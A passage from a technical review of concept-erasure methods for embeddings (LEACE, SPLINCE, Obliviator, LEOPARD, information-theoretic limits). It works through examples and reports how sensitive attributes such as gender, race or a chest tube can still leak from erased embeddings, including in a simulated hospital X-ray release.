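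For example, suppose Z is a fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1, and the embedding is two uncorrelated numbers with averages of zero, variances of 4 and 1, and covariance c = (0.4, 0.2) with Z. Since p(1 − p) = 1/4, the group averages differ by c/(1/4) = (1.6, 0.8). The overall average is zero and the groups are equally likely, so the averages are (0.8, 0.4) for Z = 1 and (−0.8, −0.4) for Z = 0.

1. Whitening halves the first number and leaves the second alone, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (0.5x₁, x₂). The group averages become (0.4, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.4).
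2. These differ along the direction (1, 1). Projecting onto it replaces both numbers with their average, 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂.
3. Unwhitening doubles the first number, which gives (0.5x₁ + x₂, 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂).
4. Subtracting this from the original gives (0.5x₁ − x₂, −0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂).

A person at (3, 1) moves to (0.5, −0.25). The group average (0.8, 0.4) moves to (0.4 − 0.4, −0.2 + 0.2) = (0, 0), and the other group's average also moves to (0, 0). The second new number is always minus half the first, so the pair now holds only as much information as one number.

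The average squared change is 2.5. A simpler method, Mean Projection, subtracts the part of each embedding that lies along the difference between the group averages. This also makes the averages equal, but here the average squared change is 3.4. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one such projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

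The example also shows why INLP can need several rounds. A least-squares classifier for Z has weights in the direction (1, 2), but the group averages differ in the direction (2, 1). Deleting the classifier's direction therefore reduces the distance between the averages only from 1.79 to 1.07. A second round would remove the remaining difference, along with everything else in the embedding.

### Tests of LEACE

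Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of the biographies. Removing one direction reduced a linear attacker's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

They also measured fairness as the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised people who really had a given profession. Erasure reduced this gap, averaged across professions (as a root mean square), from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Recipients normally train their own classifiers, so they should expect something closer to the second result, where the gap is only a fifth smaller than before erasure.

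In another test, LEACE removed 17 directions from BERT's internal vectors to erase information about 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions and still left parts of speech partly predictable.

Next, they erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models and measured how well the models could still predict text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA 30B scored 0.62 both without erasure and with random directions removed, 1.96 after LEACE, and 3.16 after SAL, which works like LEACE but without whitening. Both methods guarantee linear guardedness, so SAL's worse score suggests that it damaged more of the other information in the vectors.

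LEACE can lengthen some vectors, and in some models, applying it at successive layers made the vectors grow until the model failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in some of SAL's matrix, which never lengthens a vector.

### Variants of LEACE

LEACE does not account for the permitted task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) added a requirement that the embeddings' covariance with the task label W stay exactly the same. Its method, now known as SPLINCE, makes the smallest change that meets both this requirement and LEACE's. No matrix can meet both if the covariances with W and Z point in the same direction.

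Suppose the embedding in the worked example has covariance (1, 0) with W. LEACE changes this covariance to (0.5, −0.25). SPLINCE keeps it at (1, 0) by sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − 2x₂, 0), but its average squared change to the embedding is 5, twice that of LEACE. Both methods release only multiples of 0.5x₁ − x₂, so anyone can convert one version into the other.

Holstege and colleagues prove that this kind of conversion is always possible. So a linear classifier trained from scratch makes the same predictions on either version, provided training doesn't penalise large weights, and an unrestricted attacker learns exactly as much about Z from SPLINCE embeddings as from LEACE or Mean Projection embeddings.

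SPLINCE can help when the classifier stays fixed or when its training penalises large weights, as is common. In tests on biographies with such a penalty, SPLINCE's accuracy advantage grew as the correlation between gender and being a professor became stronger.

To test fixed classifiers, Holstege and colleagues compared how likely language models were to continue sentences about people in various jobs with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes (a plumber is probably a man) but keep that of facts (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in a job's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. After LEACE the factor was 0.85, and after SPLINCE it was 0.79. The factor for factual gender went from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE and to 24.3 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE thus strengthened the factual effect well beyond its original level, even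 though it kept the covariance fixed.

EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, has also published a free-form version. Ordinary LEACE can only multiply an embedding by a matrix and add a constant, while the free-form version can use any function of the embedding. If f(e) is the probability that a person with embedding e has the attribute, the new embedding is

r(e) = e − c (f(e) − p) / Var(f)

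No function of the embedding can ensure linear guardedness with a smaller change than this. But the custodian has to know f, from which it could also work out how well the best possible attacker could do. In practice, the custodian would have to train a neural network to estimate f.

A third version uses each person's true label. If half the people smoke, it subtracts half of δ from every smoker's embedding and adds half of δ to everyone else's. This makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings even less, but EleutherAI warns that it can make Z easier for nonlinear attackers to predict.

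To see why, suppose the embedding is always a whole number, and that smokers average 3.1 and non-smokers 2.9. The method subtracts 0.1 from each smoker's number and adds 0.1 to each non-smoker's. Both groups now average 3, but the groups are easy to tell apart because every smoker's number is 0.1 below a whole number and every non-smoker's is 0.1 above one. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch often predicted the attribute better after this treatment than before it. Ordinary LEACE applies the same function to everyone regardless of label, so it cannot add information about the attribute in this way. Custodians should therefore use ordinary LEACE if others may train networks on the embeddings.

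### Linear readers only

Suppose an embedding is a single number that is 0 for every non-smoker and −1 or 1, equally often, for smokers. Both groups average 0, so the embeddings are linearly guarded and LEACE leaves them unchanged. So does the free-form version, because c is zero. But the embedding's absolute value still identifies every smoker.

Even a linear score with a cut-off can do better than guessing. If half the people smoke, the rule "smoker if the number is above 0.5" correctly classifies all the non-smokers and half the smokers, or 75% of people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) draws the same distinction between the loss LEACE's guarantee covers and accuracy after a cut-off.

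The guarantee doesn't cover AUROC either, as He and colleagues note. If every non-smoker has the number 0, two-thirds of smokers have 1 and one-third have −2, both groups average 0. But a random smoker has a higher number than a random non-smoker two-thirds of the time, so the AUROC is 0.67.

The guarantee does not cover a recipient who trains a neural network on the embeddings. The neural attackers used by He and colleagues did well on celebrity photographs after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop all nonlinear attackers without damaging the embeddings, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. They also point out that training a second classifier on the output probabilities of a first can recover erased information, even if the first is a multiclass logistic regression.

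### The named attribute only

LEACE erases Z only as the custodian has coded it. If Z records whether a patient is over 65, erasure gives patients over 65 and all other patients the same average embedding, but patients aged 20 and 60 may still have different averages. An attribute that the custodian didn't label can also remain easy to predict. In the worked example, an attribute whose covariance with the embedding was (1, 0) would have a covariance of (0.5, −0.25) after erasure, so a linear probe could still detect it.

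The averages may also differ within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a linear classifier could fail to predict gender across a whole set of biographies and still predict it among the nurses. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen class, such as one profession. In a medical release, differences in the averages among patients with the same diagnosis would be conditional leakage.

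### The fitting data only

LEACE makes the averages equal in the sample used to calculate c and Σ, but they will usually differ in new data because sample averages contain errors. Suppose an embedding has 768 uncorrelated numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the custodian fits LEACE on 5,000 smokers and 5,000 non-smokers. For each number, the estimated difference between the groups is typically off by about √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02. Over all 768 numbers, these errors combine to a distance of about 0.02 × √768 = 0.55.

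If the true difference between the groups is much larger than this error, LEACE removes nearly all of it but leaves the groups about 0.55 apart in new data. If the numbers are normally distributed, a linear attacker with enough new labelled patients could then reach an AUROC of about 0.65. Fitting LEACE on ten times as many patients would lower the AUROC to about 0.55.

An audit on the fitting data cannot detect this problem. The groups' average embeddings are exactly equal in that data, so training a logistic regression on it drives all the weights to zero. The model then gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. This happens even if the sample represents other patients badly, so the result confirms only that the custodian applied the formula correctly.

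Testing the same probe on new patients doesn't help, because a probe with zero weights gives them all the same score too. The auditor has to use three separate groups of patients: one to fit LEACE, one to train new attackers and one to test them. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* found that linear predictors did better than a constant guess on data not used for fitting.

If a custodian tries to avoid the problem by fitting LEACE on the records it plans to release, an attacker who knows some of the labels can exploit the fact that the two groups' averages are equal. Suppose the release has four patients, each with a one-number embedding after erasure. The two smokers have 1 and −1, and so do the two non-smokers. The attacker knows that one patient with a 1 smokes and that one with a −1 does not. A probe trained on these two patients would classify positive numbers as smokers and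 negative numbers as non-smokers, and would be wrong about both of the others. An attacker who knows that LEACE has made the averages equal can reverse the rule and be right about both. In real releases, this effect shrinks as the number of records grows relative to the length of the embeddings.

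## Nonlinear erasure and what it costs

LEACE gives every group the same average embedding, which stops linear predictors but not neural networks. To stop every attacker, the custodian has to make the whole distribution of embeddings the same in every group. If E′ is the changed embedding, the goal is

P(E′ | Z) = P(E′) for every value of Z

E′ and Z are then independent, so no attacker who sees only E′ can do better than guessing, and every recipient's classifier has a demographic parity gap of zero. The hard part is keeping the other information. LEACE has a formula for linear guardedness, but nobody has found one for this goal, so the methods search for a good transformation and then test it with attacks.

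### Linear erasure in a larger space

One approach adds nonlinear features to each embedding, such as the squares and products of its numbers, and erases Z linearly from the longer list. A kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two embeddings that equals the inner product of their longer lists, makes this practical because the lists never have to be written out. The kernel (x·y + 1)² covers all squares and products of two numbers, and the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) corresponds to an infinitely long list.

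*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applied the R-LACE game to these longer lists, then trained a small network to produce ordinary embeddings with the same effect. Attackers using the same kernel could no longer predict gender, but attackers using other kernels still could.

For example, suppose an embedding is one number. Non-smokers have 1 or −1, equally often. Smokers have 0 three-quarters of the time, and otherwise 2 or −2, equally often. In both groups the numbers average 0 and their squares average 1, so by the theorem behind LEACE, a linear predictor given the number and its square cannot beat a constant guess. But x²(4 − x²) is 3 for every non-smoker and 0 for every smoker, so an attacker who can also use fourth powers can tell who smokes without error.

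### Making the groups overlap

Rate-distortion methods try to spread each group over the same space. They borrow a formula for the number of bits needed to store n vectors of length d with an error of at most ε:

volume = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) M)

M is the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors, and the determinant (det) grows as the vectors spread out in more directions. KRaM, the method that Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, also calculates a group volume, for which it sets the entries of M to zero for pairs with different values of Z. It trains a network to maximise

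group volume − λ × |total volume − original total volume|

Suppose two smokers are both at (1, 0), two non-smokers are both at (0, 1), and d/nε² is 1. The total volume and the group volume are both ½ log₂ 9, or 1.58 bits. If one smoker and one non-smoker swap places, the total stays the same but the group volume rises to ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. Without the penalty on changes in total volume, the group volume could also rise if the groups expanded but remained separate.

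An earlier method, FaRM, also uses rate-distortion, but only for attributes with distinct categories. KRaM can handle continuous ones such as age.

A large group volume does not guarantee independence, because the formula depends only on averages of squares and products. If smokers lie at the north, east, south and west points of a circle and non-smokers at the four points halfway between, both groups have the largest volume possible on that circle, but a neural network can easily tell them apart.

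Density matching compares the distributions themselves. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the difference between two groups as

average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between the groups

With a Gaussian kernel as the similarity, this difference is zero only when the distributions are identical. Take the earlier embedding, which is 0 for non-smokers and 1 or −1 for smokers, with γ = 1. The average similarity is 1 within the non-smokers, 0.51 within the smokers and 0.37 between the groups, so the difference is about 0.77, even though LEACE would leave this embedding unchanged.

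Their method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of directions from the embedding and deletes the rest, searching for the directions that minimise this difference. It worked better after an initial round of LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on frozen BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies, which have labels for gender and 28 professions:

| Method | Gender accuracy, neural attacker | Profession accuracy |
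|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE + LEOPARD, 150 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE + LEOPARD, 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

At 150 directions, LEOPARD leaked slightly less than KRaM, and its profession accuracy was 14 points higher. On tweets from the DIAL dataset, though, FaRM and KRaM hid race better and predicted sentiment more accurately. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD using only linear projections, which must delete many directions to remove an attribute the encoder stores nonlinearly.

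### How Obliviator works

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, directly penalises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Two variables are independent if no function of one is correlated with any function of the other. HSIC considers a large family of smooth functions of the embedding and of the attribute, finds the pairs that vary together most strongly, and adds up their squared covariances. For a sample of n people, the estimate is

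HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

K holds the similarity between each pair of people's embeddings, L holds the similarity between their attributes, and H subtracts the averages. The estimate is high when people with similar attributes tend to have similar embeddings. If the similarities are ordinary inner products and Z is coded as 0 or 1, HSIC is the squared length of the covariance that LEACE sets to zero. With Gaussian kernels, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

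When the two groups are the same size and L is 1 for pairs of people with the same attribute and 0 for all other pairs, HSIC is one-eighth of the difference that LEOPARD minimises. In the example above, that is 0.77/8, or about 0.10. The two methods therefore have nearly the same objective when Z has two values. They differ mainly in the transformations they allow and in how they preserve other information.

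Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. A small neural network transforms the current embeddings. Training lowers the output's HSIC with Z and raises its HSIC with the original embeddings, with the network's own input and, if the custodian has them, with the task labels W.
2. A matrix calculation finds functions of the network's output that vary most closely with the information worth keeping, while having zero covariance with Z in the sample. Their values become the input to the next round.

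The second step makes useful information easier for the next network to preserve. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without this step, the accuracy of gender attacks fell at first but then levelled off above chance.

### Reading a utility-erasure curve

After each round of erasure, Akbari and colleagues train new attackers on the embeddings and plot task accuracy against the best attacker's accuracy, with attacker accuracy on the horizontal axis. The resulting utility-erasure curve starts at the right, with the original embeddings, and moves left as erasure proceeds. A flat curve means that erasure barely reduces task accuracy, and a steep drop near the left edge means that removing the last traces of sensitive information reduces it sharply. Two methods can be compared by their task accuracy at the same attacker accuracy. If a curve stops before attacker accuracy falls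 to the majority-class rate, the method has not fully erased the sensitive information.

The table below gives points from four such curves. The embeddings come from DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis in tweets, and the permitted task is predicting sentiment. In the 80% column, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English, the dataset's proxy for race.

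| Accuracy of race attacker | Sentiment accuracy, 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point with balanced data and by almost 15 points with the most skewed data. Some loss is unavoidable when race and sentiment are correlated, but Akbari and colleagues also attribute part of the loss to the sample, which makes HSIC a biased estimate of how strongly the two depend on each other in the wider population. A custodian whose erasure data come from one unusual hospital would have the same problem.

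In the main experiments, Obliviator brought attackers close to the majority-class rate on all three benchmarks. The best earlier method in the comparison left them well above it:

| Benchmark | Attribute | Gap above chance, fine-tuned BERT | Gap above chance, frozen BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL, whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 12 points | 12 points |
| DIAL, sentiment | Race | 13 points | 9 points |
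| Bias in Bios, profession | Gender | 14 points | 8 points |

The fine-tuned BERT had further training on the permitted task. Obliviator used the task labels during erasure in the fine-tuned tests but not in the frozen ones.

Erasure also made predictions more equal. On the frozen mention embeddings, the demographic parity gap fell from 21.9 points to 0.6.

The 8-point gap on frozen biographies is larger than the one Saillenfest and Lemberger found for the same earlier methods. In their tests, KRaM left gender only about 3 points above chance. The attackers differed, and the settings may have too. Saillenfest and Lemberger used standard neural networks from a software library, while Akbari and colleagues reported the best of ten attacks, seven of which used support vector machines, which classify people by their similarity to selected training examples.

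### How much information can survive

How much must perfect erasure cost? Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, prove that if E′ is independent of Z, then

I(E′; E) ≤ H(E | Z)

The left side is the information that the new embedding keeps about the original one. The right side is the uncertainty that remains about the original embedding once Z is known. The inequality holds because E′ depends on Z only through E, so the information E′ carries about E is the sum of two terms. The first is the information E′ carries about Z, which is zero. The second is the information E′ carries about E once Z is known, which cannot exceed H(E | Z).

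Under this limit, perfect erasure has to remove only H(E) − H(E | Z) of the original embedding's H(E) bits, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no attribute.

Erasure can reach this limit only when the possible embeddings in each group have the same list of probabilities. Suppose smokers have embedding x₁ 70% of the time and x₂ 30% of the time, while non-smokers have x₃ 70% of the time and x₄ 30% of the time. The custodian can replace x₁ and x₃ with one new embedding, a, and x₂ and x₄ with another, b. In both groups, a then occurs 70% of the time, so the new embedding carries no information about smoking and keeps all 0.88 bits that the limit allows.

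If x₃ and x₄ are equally likely instead, this matching fails. The custodian can still achieve independence by randomising: x₃ becomes a, x₂ and x₄ become b, and x₁ becomes a with probability 5/7 and b otherwise. The output is then a with probability 1/2 in both groups. If the groups are equally large, about 0.70 bits survive, compared with a limit of 0.94. Finding the best randomisation is computationally hard in general, so *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses an approximation.

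These bits may be useless to a recipient. If x₁ belongs to sick smokers and x₃ to healthy non-smokers, a recipient can no longer tell from a who is sick, even though someone who also knew Z could recover the original embedding exactly. The limit applies to information about the original embedding, not about the permitted task.

The proof also assumes that only finitely many embeddings are possible and that no embedding occurs in two groups. Finiteness is reasonable for word embeddings, because a vocabulary is finite, but every new X-ray has a new embedding. If a custodian treats 1,000 smokers' and 1,000 non-smokers' X-rays as the only possible ones, each has the same probability, and pairing them at random formally achieves perfect erasure. But the pairing doesn't specify how to change the next patient's embedding. If the embeddings are continuous, H(E | Z) is generally infinite, so the limit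 rules nothing out. For tests on real text embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer applied.

### Reconstruction with independence

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, turn the same reasoning into a training method. An encoder network produces E′, and a decoder receives E′ together with the true value of Z and tries to rebuild the original embedding. Training minimises

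reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(E′, Z)

As in Moyer and colleagues' method, E′ does not need to store Z. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and E′ is independent of Z, then E′ reaches the limit H(E | Z). The proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of Z, which is false for sex and many diseases, for example. In a simulation that increasingly violated this assumption, attackers did no better than chance, and the method lost more of the information that overlapped with Z but kept the rest.

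Simai and colleagues also argue that Obliviator preserves information in the wrong way, because a high HSIC with the original embedding isn't the same as keeping the most information. For example, multiplying every embedding by 0.001 loses nothing, because it can be reversed, but with a fixed kernel it makes all the embeddings look alike and pushes HSIC towards zero. Obliviator rescales its embeddings, which they say reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

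On frozen BERT embeddings of the biographies, when attackers could predict gender with about 56% accuracy, profession accuracy was about 74% with Simai and colleagues' method. With Obliviator, it was about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. For every method, Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best balance of utility and leakage, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

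### Testing the claim of protection against all attackers

Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of optimal erasure, but they conclude that Obliviator consistently achieves full erasure because zero HSIC implies independence. That implication holds for the true HSIC with an exact kernel. Obliviator minimises an estimate from a finite sample and approximates the kernel with a few thousand random features.

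An attacker can also succeed when HSIC is small. Suppose each embedding is a whole number from 0 to 99, even for smokers and odd for everyone else. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 10 barely distinguishes neighbouring numbers, so HSIC is close to zero, but an attacker can identify every smoker by checking whether the number is even.

The attacks used to confirm erasure can also miss a leak. In one of Akbari and colleagues' trials with a single, deeper network, neural attackers were at chance while a support vector machine predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine, so they had failed only because the data were hard to train on. To check Obliviator further, the team measured how well a five-layer network could fit its own training data. By the end of erasure, the network's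 accuracy was near chance even on that data. This is better evidence of erasure than a failure on new people, but it covers only one type of network.

Simai and colleagues tested independence more directly. They calculated the exact HSIC on held-out tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to estimate the values expected by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size and counted how often the HSIC with the real labels was significantly high at the 5% level. If the embeddings are independent of race, this should happen in about one test in 20.

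| Tweets per sample | Failed tests, mention task | Failed tests, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erased embeddings are therefore not independent of race. The remaining dependence is weak (HSIC had fallen at least 67-fold), and an auditor with 1,000 tweets would not have detected it. On the mention task, guessing gave 50.1% accuracy in predicting race. A four-layer neural attacker reached 52.9%, and an attacker that copied the labels of the most similar embeddings reached 57.3%.

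It is also uncertain how much task accuracy erasure sacrifices. Obliviator lost less profession accuracy on embeddings from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than on BERT's, and it lost little when given profession labels. Akbari and colleagues infer that more capable models separate gender from profession better, and that the trade-off may reflect the model more than any real-world link between the two. But Simai and colleagues' results on the same benchmark suggest that the difference comes from the erasure method. Their method lost about 6 points of profession accuracy on BERT and 8 on DeepSeek when gender attackers were 56% to 57% accurate, so the larger model had no advantage.

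Both comparisons also rely on biographies, where pronouns and names usually reveal the person's gender. An encoder may be able to separate those words from a person's profession more easily than it could separate a patient's sex from the anatomy in an X-ray.

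## A simulated hospital release with one permitted task

He and colleagues tested concept erasure on X-rays by simulating a plausible hospital release. The custodian shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that recipients can train classifiers to detect pneumothorax (the permitted label W), but wants to hide whether each patient has a chest tube (the sensitive attribute Z). W and Z are strongly associated because doctors use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax. Ordinary concept erasure then removes some information that recipients need and leaves much of what the custodian wanted to hide.

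### The roles and the data

The images are the 19,237 New Zealand X-rays mentioned earlier, from Dunedin Hospital. Experts marked the tubes and pneumothoraces by hand. He and colleagues wanted images that the encoders had not seen in training, because a hospital's own images would also be new to them. They used three frozen encoders: RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays; BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; and DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The results below are for RAD-DINO unless stated otherwise.

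Each of five groups of patients served in turn as the test set. The custodian fitted the eraser on 80% of the remaining patients, and the honest recipient trained pneumothorax classifiers on the same 80%. The attacker knew the tube status of the other 20% and trained on their erased embeddings. Each attack used both a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the reported score comes from whichever did better on validation data.

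### What the diagnosis alone gives away

The image counts show how well imputation, which uses only W to infer Z, works here:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

A tube appears in 39% of images with a pneumothorax and 1% of those without one. Anyone who learns the diagnosis therefore learns something about the treatment, and no change to the embeddings can prevent that.

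Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argued in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that auditors should subtract this kind of inference. They found that earlier attacks on trained models revealed no more about people in the training data than an attacker could infer from population statistics without the model. He et al. apply the same idea to embeddings by calculating the highest AUROC anyone can reach from W alone, which they call the imputation ceiling.

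AUROC compares every image with a tube to every image without one, which makes 1,423 × 17,814, or about 25.3 million pairs. Someone who ranks images by diagnosis alone gets these results:

- In 78.45% of pairs, only the image with the tube shows a pneumothorax, so the ranking is right.
- In 1.30%, only the image without the tube does, so the ranking is wrong.
- In 20.25%, the diagnoses are the same, so the images tie.

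Ties count as half, so the ceiling is 0.7845 + 0.2025/2 = 0.886. There is also a shorter formula. The association β is the share of tube images that show a pneumothorax minus the share of other images that do:

β = 1,253/1,423 − 1,943/17,814 = 0.881 − 0.109 = 0.77

The ceiling is ½ + |β|/2.

The ceiling depends on the patients in the release. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of X-rays from Munich in which 1,082 of the 1,476 images with a pneumothorax have a tube, as do 627 of the 4,782 images without a pneumothorax. Those counts give an association of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.77. An attack that scored 0.80 would be below the ceiling in Dunedin but above it in Munich, so a custodian can't use another hospital's ceiling.

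Imputation can still do harm. Stadler and colleagues call it fundamental leakage and warn that it can reveal things people did not expect to disclose when they agreed to the task. But a custodian who has decided to release the diagnosis has already accepted that risk, so the remaining question is how much more the embeddings reveal.

### Leakage beyond the diagnosis

To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues give the attacker the true diagnosis along with the embedding and score only the 20.25% of pairs in which both images have the same diagnosis. The diagnosis can't help rank these pairs, so a score above 0.5 has to come from the embeddings.

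An attack score above the ceiling over all pairs also proves conditional leakage. If the embeddings revealed nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, anyone who knew a patient's diagnosis could pick a random embedding from patients with the same diagnosis, and it would be as informative about the tube as the patient's own. An attacker could then score no higher with the embeddings than with the diagnosis alone. The unprotected embeddings scored 0.934, well above the ceiling of 0.886, so they reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does.

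A score below the ceiling proves nothing, because an attacker can get one and still tell apart patients with the same diagnosis. Almost 80% of the pairs compare patients with different diagnoses, and ranking those pairs badly lowers the overall score.

### Two audits that pass

He and colleagues applied LEACE to the embeddings and ran two common audits. The first trained a linear probe for the tube on the same data used to fit LEACE. The probe scored exactly 0.5, which LEACE guarantees on that data.

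The second compares an attack with what the task label alone reveals. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) used an early version of this baseline to measure how accurately image labels in two datasets predict a person's gender (about 68% in both). Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) used it in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* to assess embeddings of face photographs sent over a noisy channel. The permitted task was to detect smiles, and the secret was the person's sex. Their attacker was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for guessing from the smile label, and they concluded that the embeddings revealed no more than the task prediction did. However, their unprotected embeddings also passed this test, at 56.9%, which suggests that it does not distinguish protected embeddings from unprotected ones.

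In the hospital release, the attack on LEACE embeddings scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so the release passed the second audit too. Yet the attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.771 among patients who shared it (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), above the 0.578 threshold that He and colleagues had set for a real leak. They based that threshold on attacks trained on shuffled tube labels.

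This attacker could rank patients by diagnosis and break ties with the embedding-based score. The attacker would get 78.45% of pairs right from the diagnosis and 77.1% of the tied pairs right from the embeddings, for an AUROC of about 0.94. An audit that gave its attacker the diagnosis would therefore have caught the leak even when scoring all pairs.

### Why the two goals conflict

LEACE equalises the average embeddings of patients with and without a tube across the whole population, but the custodian needs them to be equal among patients with the same diagnosis. A small example shows the difference. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for others, the second is 1 for patients with a tube and 0 for others, and both include some independent noise. LEACE removes one direction, after which the embedding holds only multiples of

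first number − 0.77 × second number

The averages of this quantity are:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |

With the Dunedin proportions, LEACE works as intended, since patients with and without a tube both average 0.11 overall. But in each row, patients with a tube are 0.77 lower than those without one, and an attacker who knows the row can use that difference.

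He and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid this conflict. Let a be the average released embedding of patients with a pneumothorax, and b the average for everyone else.

1. Assume that erasure has succeeded within both diagnosis groups. Patients with a pneumothorax then average a whether or not they have a tube, and all other patients average b.
2. Of the patients with a tube, 88.1% have a pneumothorax, so their average is 0.881a + 0.119b. For patients without a tube, it is 0.109a + 0.891b.
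3. Subtracting gives 0.77(a − b), or β(a − b) in general.
4. Erasure over the whole population requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, a must equal b.
5. By the theorem behind LEACE, if a equals b, no linear classifier can predict pneumothorax better than a constant guess.

So if W and Z are associated, a custodian who wants linear classifiers to work can have either kind of erasure but not both. SPLINCE, the variant by Holstege and colleagues that preserves the linear task signal, must therefore leave conditional leakage.

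The same steps work with whole distributions in place of averages. Nonlinear erasure that makes the embeddings independent of Z must therefore leave conditional leakage whenever the embeddings still contain any information about W. The previous section's methods aim for this independence, so the limit applies even if they fully achieve it. Researchers in fair classification already knew this form of the result.

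If β is zero, the two goals no longer conflict, but LEACE can still fail to meet the second. It removes a single direction, and the embeddings may encode the tube along different directions for patients with and without a pneumothorax.

### Who pays for erasing the wrong thing

Before erasure, a linear classifier in the example is also more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found that an established classifier detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.94 in patients with a tube and 0.77 in those without. The gap can be much smaller. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.840 and 0.812, respectively, for probes on a newer encoder.

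LEACE reverses this advantage. In the table above, a patient with both a pneumothorax and a tube is 0.23 above a patient with neither, while a patient with an untreated pneumothorax is 1 above. In the Dunedin data, the linear classifier's AUROC for telling treated pneumothoraces from images with neither finding fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while for untreated pneumothoraces it fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

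A custodian can estimate this damage before erasing anything. Let A be the classifier's AUROC among patients with the same tube status. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and A is the same with and without a tube, the AUROC for treated pneumothoraces against images with neither finding will be

Φ((1 − β) × Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A = 0.85 and β = 0.77, the result is 0.59. Using a version that allows A to differ between the groups, He and colleagues predicted that comparisons between patients with different tube status would cost the classifier 0.146 of its overall AUROC. The actual cost was 0.128. The prediction was too high because LEACE equalises the averages only approximately in new patients.

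### Erasing within diagnosis groups

He and colleagues' own method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), changes what the formula removes:

1. Among patients with a pneumothorax, calculate the covariance between the embedding and tube status. Do the same among the other patients. This gives two vectors, c₁ and c₀.
2. Whiten the embeddings of all patients together, as in LEACE.
3. Remove the directions of both whitened vectors, then undo the whitening.

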